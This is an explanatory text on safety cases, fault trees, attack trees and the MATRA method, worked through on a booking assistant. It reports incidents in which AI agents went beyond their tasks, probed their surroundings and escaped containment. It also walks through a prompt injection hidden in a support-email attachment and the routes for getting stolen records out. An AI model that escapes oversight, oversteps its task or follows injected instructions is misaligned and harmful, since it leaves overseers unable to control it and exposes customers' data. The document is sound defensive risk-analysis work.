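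Grading the agents is harder than grading people, because RAND's scale is based on staff, time and money. OpenAI's agents started inside the network and found several previously unknown flaws within weeks, which puts them closer to OC3, the grade for criminal syndicates and insiders, than to a lone professional. The Claude models used only basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, but they may have needed nothing better, so a tester should grade an agent by the most it has managed in any test.

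Both approaches are necessary, because they answer different parts of the same calculation:

P(top event) = P(agent acts beyond its task) × P(it finds a route out, given that it does) × P(nobody stops it, given both)

The first probability is a failure rate, which the tester can measure on a set of tasks that includes some impossible ones. The other two depend on what a capable agent can do when it looks for a way around the controls, so the tester should estimate them as if the agent were an adversary.

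Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent in 1,000 goes beyond its task, and that one in ten of those escapes before anyone stops it. Among 20,000 agents, the chance of at least one escape is 86%. If better instructions make the behaviour a hundred times rarer, the chance falls to 2%. Both figures assume that the agents act independently. If the first agent to escape can show the others how, hundreds more may escape.

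The Anthropic incidents show why a low failure rate isn't enough. A model that mistakes the internet for a simulation may behave well by its own account and still break into a real company. But a tester who assumes the model is an adversary and checks only containment could miss the broken tasks that led OpenAI's agents to look for a way out. METR's questions for such investigations cover both problems. According to The Decoder, they include whether agents deceived people, colluded or would have done something worse, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

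### Safety cases

When staff at OpenAI saw the alert on 27 June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so the burden of proof is now on whoever wants to continue.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, prepared before the work begins and supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them for regulators. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed to require safety cases before training continues.

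The fault tree shows what a developer would have to argue in such a document. The top event can't happen if agents have no route out, if they never go beyond their tasks, or if someone always stops them in time. Any one of these claims would be enough if it were certain, but in practice none is, so the developer needs evidence for at least two that don't fail for the same reason.

- For containment, the evidence could be attacks by skilled testers and by the agents themselves. OpenAI's repair before 7 July would not have been enough, since it dealt with the known flaws and agents soon found another.
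- For conduct, the evidence could be test runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one agent in 20,000 misbehaves, a developer needs about 60,000 independent runs without a failure. The runs must include impossible tasks and agents that can communicate.
- For the response, the evidence could be unannounced drills that measure how long staff take to shut down a test.

A safety case is needed before training continues, and not only before release, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released. OpenAI also found that the model probed its surroundings increasingly often during one training run, partly because it was rewarded when this worked. A safety case written at the start of that run would have been out of date by the end, so the developer would have to renew it as the model changes.

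Like a fault tree, a safety case can look complete even when its writer has left out a cause. A developer that wants to resume training also has a reason to find its own argument convincing. An independent reviewer can reduce this problem, but would need wider access than METR had at OpenAI, where its investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. METR expects a full investigation of an incident to take weeks or months, and a developer would have to keep training paused during a review of similar depth.

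The booking developer could write a safety case on one page. The claim might be that the assistant cannot permanently destroy paid bookings, whatever it is trying to do. The argument would be that the assistant's database account can't delete them, that the assistant can't reach any other account, and that a daily backup is stored where it has no access. For evidence, the developer could give the assistant an impossible task on a copy of the system and see what it tries.

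## Combining the methods in an attack tree

The booking developer now has a fault tree for cancelled bookings, a list of 42 paths through the assistant and a rough grade for each likely attacker. An attack tree can combine these. It breaks an attacker's goal into the steps and alternatives that achieve it. The paths become its branches, and the attacker's grade helps determine which branches matter.

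Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) uses a safe as an example. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for the safe to be installed badly. These are alternatives, so they join at an OR. To overhear the combination, the thief must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it, so those two steps join at an AND.

### How costs pass up the tree

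The analyst gives every step at the bottom of the tree a value and works upward. If the value is a cost, an OR node has the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node has the total cost of its branches. All the costs in this tree for the booking business are invented.

```
Obtain other customers' booking records                  $310
└── OR
    ├── Use the assistant                                $310
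    │   └── AND
    │       ├── Write an email that the assistant obeys  $300
    │       └── Get the records out                      $10
    │           └── OR
    │               ├── Assistant emails them            $10
    │               └── Assistant puts them in an        $50
    │                   image's web address
    ├── Break into the booking website                   $6,000
    └── Bribe someone at the hosting company             $20,000
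```

The cheapest attack costs $310. If the developer stops the assistant from emailing records, the attacker can switch to the image for $350. If the developer blocks both routes, the cheapest remaining attack is the $6,000 break-in. An OC1 operation, which has up to $1,000, can't afford that, but an OC2 operation with $10,000 can. Strengthening the website first would not have stopped either attacker, since both could still use the assistant for $310.

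Schneier's example shows the same limit on what a single fix can do. The cheapest way into his safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, which is the cost of threatening the person instead.

Besides cost, an analyst can mark each step as legal or illegal, or record the skill it takes, and then look for the cheapest legal attack or the best attack for someone with little skill. Schneier points out that a company can usually ignore bribery and blackmail if it is worried about bored graduate students, but not if it is worried about organised crime.

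The rule for combining values at a gate has to suit the quantity being measured. If one burglar has to switch off an alarm and then quiet a dog, the total time is the sum of both, but if two burglars do these jobs at once, it is the time of the slower job. Some attack trees have a separate gate, the sequential AND, for steps that must follow one another. Calculating values upward branch by branch also assumes that no step appears in two places. If both halves of an AND need the same rented server, adding their costs counts the server twice.

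### Why past frequency misleads

*Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) shows that a basic attack tree has the same mathematical structure as a basic fault tree. Both reduce to minimal cut sets. At an OR gate in a fault tree, analysts usually calculate the probability that any of the causes occurs, whereas in an attack tree they typically take the probability of the branch most likely to succeed, because an attacker may pick that route instead of trying them all.

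One of Budde and colleagues' examples comes to 0.455 as a fault tree and 0.35 as an attack tree. Those results would follow, for instance, if success required one step with a probability of 0.7 and then either of two steps with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3:

- Either of the two will do: 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.455
- The attacker picks the better one: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

The lower figure applies to an attacker who gets one attempt, and the higher figure to one who can try the other route after failing.

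Records of past attacks are a poor basis for the probabilities in an attack tree because attackers choose their routes. Suppose the developer's logs show 100 attempted attacks last year, 95 by email and five through web pages. If these were independent component failures, removing the email route would remove 95% of the problem, because fixing one component does not make another fail more often. But attackers who find the email route closed can switch to web pages, so last year's five attempts do not reliably predict next year's number. Attackers can also switch to routes that are missing from the logs because nobody has needed them yet.

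Past frequency is a better guide to attackers who send one crude attack to thousands of targets and never change it. Incident records can also show which steps attackers depend on. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) reports that MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, the booking developer's assistant, to its ATLAS catalogue and identified "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". In an attack tree, a chokepoint would be a step that many routes share, so blocking it leaves an attacker with fewer alternatives.

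### Accidents and attacks in one tree

A customer loses an appointment whether a faulty query or a competitor deletes it. Kumar and Stoelinga (2017) therefore combined fault trees and attack trees in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees*, with systems such as power plants and medical devices in mind. An attack-fault tree has one top event, whose causes can be failures, deliberate acts or both.

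*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person. A damaged rotor or a loss of control over the drone's path can cause the crash. Control can fail because of a miscalculation or lost messages, and an attacker can cause message loss by flooding the connection. The attack tree joins the fault tree at the event "Messages get lost".

Kumar and Stoelinga's method can find the most likely attack path or the most expensive failure, and it can limit the search by time and budget. The booking developer could use it to find the most likely way for an attacker with $1,000 to cause the loss of paid bookings within a week.

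To turn the cancelled-bookings tree into an attack-fault tree, the developer adds "assistant obeys a hostile email" beside the faulty query and the misread instruction. All three lead to a wrong command that must get past the reviewing model and the developer. But the miss rate of these checks depends on the cause, so the tree must include one rate for faults and another for attacks. In an earlier invented example, both checks missed 15% of ordinary wrong commands and 72% of the hard ones that an attacker would send.

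The combined tree also needs a common time period, because the accident probabilities are per request and the attack probabilities are per attempt. Over 2,000 requests, the expected number of losses from accidents is 2,000 × 0.003 × 0.15 = 0.9, which gives a 59% chance of at least one. Suppose a competitor sends one email in that period, with a 30% chance that the assistant prepares the deletion. The attack then has a 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.216 probability of success, and the chance of at least one loss from either cause rises to 68%. The developer can report both percentages without guessing how likely the competitor is to try.

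Steiner and Liggesmeyer give probabilities only to faults and consider a scale such as low, medium and high more sensible for attacks. This avoids false precision, but an analyst can't multiply "high" by 0.003, so a tree with both kinds of value needs its own method of analysis.

Attack-fault trees still have little practical evidence behind them. Kumar and Stoelinga tried theirs on three case studies. Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues (2021) surveyed joint safety and security models and found that large case studies of how safety and security interact were missing. Budde and colleagues also found no combined tree that included defences, but *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) has since proposed one.

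### From assets to impact scenarios

MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues demonstrated on the booking assistant, scores accidents and attacks the same way but draws a separate tree for each. It uses three-point ratings instead of probabilities. The analyst starts with the business's seven assets and asks the owner how bad it would be if a given threat source broke each asset's confidentiality (someone reads it), integrity (someone changes it) or availability (nobody can use it).

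Low impact means limited disruption and a straightforward recovery. Moderate impact means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes extra resources. High impact means major disruption, or large financial or reputational losses, with a slow or impossible recovery. The answers produce nine impact scenarios.

| Asset | Scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Someone steals the keys to outside services | High |
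| Messaging accounts | Customers or contacts receive unauthorised messages | High |
| Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| Memory | Someone plants false entries | Moderate |
| Live database | Heavy queries stop bookings and payments | High |
| Live database | Someone steals customers' personal data and bookings | High |
| The agent itself | A changed setting weakens its security | High |
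| Live database | Booking or invoice records become corrupt | High |
| End users | Messages from the assistant trick customers into giving up their passwords | High |

Eight of the nine scenarios have the same impact, so the developer's choice of what to fix first depends almost entirely on likelihood.

### Rating an attack vector

Each scenario becomes the root of a tree. The objectives below it must all succeed. Each objective has one or more techniques, and each technique has vectors, which are the concrete ways to use it against this system. For example, indirect prompt injection is a technique, and injection through a support email is one of its vectors. The analyst takes techniques from public catalogues and uses the data flow diagram to find the vectors.

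Every vector receives two ratings. *Capability fit* compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires.

| Attacker's capability | Vector needs low skill | Vector needs moderate skill | Vector needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High fit | Moderate fit | Low fit |
| Moderate | High fit | High fit | Moderate fit |
| High | High fit | High fit | High fit |

*Residual success likelihood* is how likely the vector is to work given the controls already in place. If no controls impede the vector, the rating is High. Another table combines the two ratings into the vector's likelihood.

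| Capability fit | Residual success Low | Residual success Moderate | Residual success High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The analyst gives each objective the likelihood rating of its most likely vector, because an attacker will use the easiest route. The scenario gets the rating of its least likely objective, because the attacker has to achieve every objective. To calculate risk, the analyst scores Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, and multiplies likelihood by impact. A result of 9 is "very high" risk, 6 is "high", 3 or 4 is "moderate", 2 is "low" and 1 is "very low".

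### A customer steals other customers' records

Van hamme and colleagues work through an example in which a malicious customer with low capability steals customer data. The customer sends a support email with an attachment that contains instructions to look up other customers' records and send them out. The instructions are hidden, for example in characters that don't show on the screen. The assistant can read the attachment and follow the instructions within a single turn, before the developer sees a reply.

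The theft has two objectives, manipulating the model and getting the data out. The likelihood of manipulation stays at High whatever the developer does, because the assistant's job includes reading customers' emails. The developer can therefore lower the score for the theft only by making it harder to get the data out. The table shows the likelihood of each way of doing so, assuming a Moderate capability fit.

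| Way out | Default | With sandbox | With sandbox, email allow-list and cleaned replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command sends data to a website | High | Low | Low |
| Assistant emails the data | High | High | Low |
| Telegram reply contains an image whose address carries the data | High | High | Low |
| Telegram reply contains a link whose address carries the data | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
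| **Likeliest way out** | High | High | Low |
| **Risk (impact is High)** | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The link starts at Moderate because the developer has to click on it. Telegram loads the image automatically, so that route needs no click.

The sandbox cuts the shell off from the network but leaves the score at 9, because the messaging tool runs outside it. The assistant can still email the records or put them in a reply to the developer. These routes need their own controls. An allow-list restricts who can receive the assistant's emails, and output cleaning removes or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data before a reply reaches Telegram. The sandbox also has to stay on, or the shell could again send the records out and the score would return to 9.

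The result of 3 also depends on the capability fit. If getting the data out takes moderate skill, a low-skilled customer has a Moderate fit, and a blocked route is rated Low. If it takes little skill, the fit is High, a blocked route is rated Moderate in the combination table, and the risk falls only to 6. A High fit is plausible because Van hamme and colleagues describe the attack as needing no technical skill beyond writing a convincing message. But the combination table may be flawed, since a control that completely closes a route closes it to attackers of any skill level.

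The email allow-list looks weaker than its rating. The thief in this scenario is a customer, and the assistant has to answer customers. If customers' addresses are on the list, the assistant can send the stolen records to the thief in an ordinary reply. The browser also runs outside the sandbox, and neither added control would stop it from opening an address that contains stolen data. Under MATRA's rule, a single exit that remains High returns the whole scenario to 9, so the developer would need to check both exits before trusting the score of 3.

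The developer can find a more robust fix by adding access to the records as a third objective. The published tree omits this objective because the assistant already has that access. If the assistant could use only one database account, which returned only the email sender's own bookings, this objective would be Low and the risk would be 3, even if every exit stayed open.

### An accident corrupts the bookings

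Another scenario involves no attacker. The developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the assistant's query omits the payment condition, as in the cancelled-bookings tree. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund completed transactions, and the reporting dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

This scenario also has two objectives, although nobody pursues them. The model must produce a wrong query, and the query must change the data. Capability fit does not apply to an accident, so the analyst estimates how likely the event is to occur by itself. Van hamme and colleagues rate a wrong query as Moderate. No control reduces that likelihood, but they do not raise the rating above Moderate to account for the missing controls.

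The second objective is rated High by default because the assistant can write anything to the database. The lower of the two ratings is Moderate, which gives a risk of 2 × 3 = 6. With a read-only database account, the model makes just as many mistakes, but they can't change any bookings. This reduces the second objective's rating to Low and the risk to 1 × 3 = 3.

The impact rating is open to question. Van hamme and colleagues rate corruption of the database as High if an attacker causes it and Moderate if it is accidental, and they give each scenario the highest rating from any source. With the accidental rating, the scores would be 4 and 2 instead of 6 and 3. The account helps either way, but this scenario would rank lower against the others.

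A read-only account also stops the assistant from cancelling bookings, which is what the developer asked it to do. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that the database hold each change until a person confirms it. This lets the assistant cancel bookings but relies on the developer to notice the missing condition.

Neither control would prevent the theft of records, which only requires reading them. A read-only account also wouldn't stop a competitor from using a hostile web page to make the assistant run an enormous query. A query that pairs every booking with every other would turn 10,000 bookings into 100 million rows, and the booking site can stop working for everyone. Van hamme and colleagues reduce this scenario from 9 to 3 by limiting how long a query can run, how much work it can involve and how many connections can be open. The sandbox doesn't help with either database scenario,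 because the assistant needs database access to do its job.

### Testing the scoring rule

MATRA's rule of taking the best vector and then the weakest objective is easy to apply, but its result can be too high or too low. Replacing the ratings with probabilities shows how large the error is.

Suppose an objective has five independent vectors, each with a 0.3 chance of success, and the attacker can try them all. The rule gives the objective 0.3. The chance that at least one works is:

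1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

Now suppose a scenario needs two independent objectives, each with a chance of 0.5. The rule gives 0.5, but the chance that both succeed is:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The rule can only underestimate the chance of success where vectors are alternatives, since having more routes never makes success less likely than the best route alone. It can only overestimate that chance where objectives must all succeed. These errors need not cancel out. With two independent objectives and five vectors for each, every vector having a 0.3 chance of success, the true chance is 0.83 × 0.83, or about 0.69. With one vector for each, it is 0.09. The rule gives 0.3 in both cases.

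How much this matters depends on whether the steps are independent. If an attacker sends the same hidden instruction by email, on a web page and in a customer's name, the same model processes it each time, so the attempts may all succeed or all fail. The chance of success would then stay close to 0.3. The objectives are probably linked too. A model that obeys a stranger's instruction to look up records will probably also obey the instruction to send them. If it obeys the first instruction half the time, and nearly always obeys the second when it has obeyed the first, the chance that it obeys both is close to the rule's 0.5.

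Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They partly address this by also looking at the full attack surface, which includes every feasible vector, not only the easiest. In the theft scenario, the sandbox leaves the score at 9 but reduces the number of exits rated High from three to two. A developer who looked only at the score might conclude that the sandbox was useless and switch it off, even though the score can't fall to 3 without it.

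The full view also shows the risk that remains after the score has improved. Four exits rated Low pose more risk together than one does alone. If each had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who tried all four would succeed about 19% of the time. Van hamme and colleagues leave a formal way of combining paths to future work. Until there is one, the developer could give the most important vectors rough probabilities and calculate the result twice, once as if they were independent and once as if they succeeded or failed together. The gap between the two results would show how much the estimate depends on assuming independence.

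The final numbers are only ranks, so a fall from 9 to 3 does not mean the risk has fallen by two thirds. A score of 3 can describe either an unlikely disaster or a frequent nuisance. The ratings come from expert judgement, and Van hamme and colleagues suggest that tests with hostile inputs or logs from real use could improve them. The developer could start by sending a few dozen hostile emails to a copy of the assistant.

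### One system or a whole class

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI considered using attack trees to model cyberattacks on whole classes of target, such as small companies or power networks, but decided against it. An attack tree describes a particular system, so they would have had to choose one typical network to represent thousands, and the tree could not have shown how AI's help to an attacker might vary between them. Data on particular network set-ups are also scarce. A detailed tree needs many estimates, including how each step depends on others, which experts may be unable to provide. More parameters also increase the risk of overfitting the little data available.

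The number of estimates grows quickly with the size of the tree. SaferAI's ransomware study needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert for ten factors. At that rate, a tree with forty vectors would need 200 sets from each expert, not counting estimates of how the vectors affect one another.

SaferAI's model assigns a single probability to each broad tactic, which keeps the questions manageable but loses detail. For example, an attacker may have to move between computers several times, and the second move is often easier because the first revealed a method that works. The model also treats each tactic as a complete success or a complete failure, so it can't represent an attacker who steals only half the data. It also leaves out steps that improve an attacker's chances but aren't essential.

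An attack tree suits the booking developer, who can list the assistant's exits and change them one at a time. SaferAI's approach would combine those exits into a single figure for data theft, averaged over many companies, which would hide the difference between a sandbox and an email allow-list. But an insurer estimating how much ransomware will cost small businesses next year can't draw a tree for each of them, and a tree for one business would reveal little about the rest. An AI company estimating how much harm its next model could add has the same problem.

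Some cases fall in between, because thousands of people run the same software with similar settings. Schneier argued that analysts should reuse attack trees, so that someone building a system from existing parts can take the results for each part from a specialist. Security researchers could publish a tree for OpenClaw's default configuration, and each business could add its own data, tools and likely attackers. The shared part would save a solo developer most of the work, but only if the developer checked that the settings matched. A tree that assumes the sandbox is on would be wrong for the booking business, which has its sandbox off.
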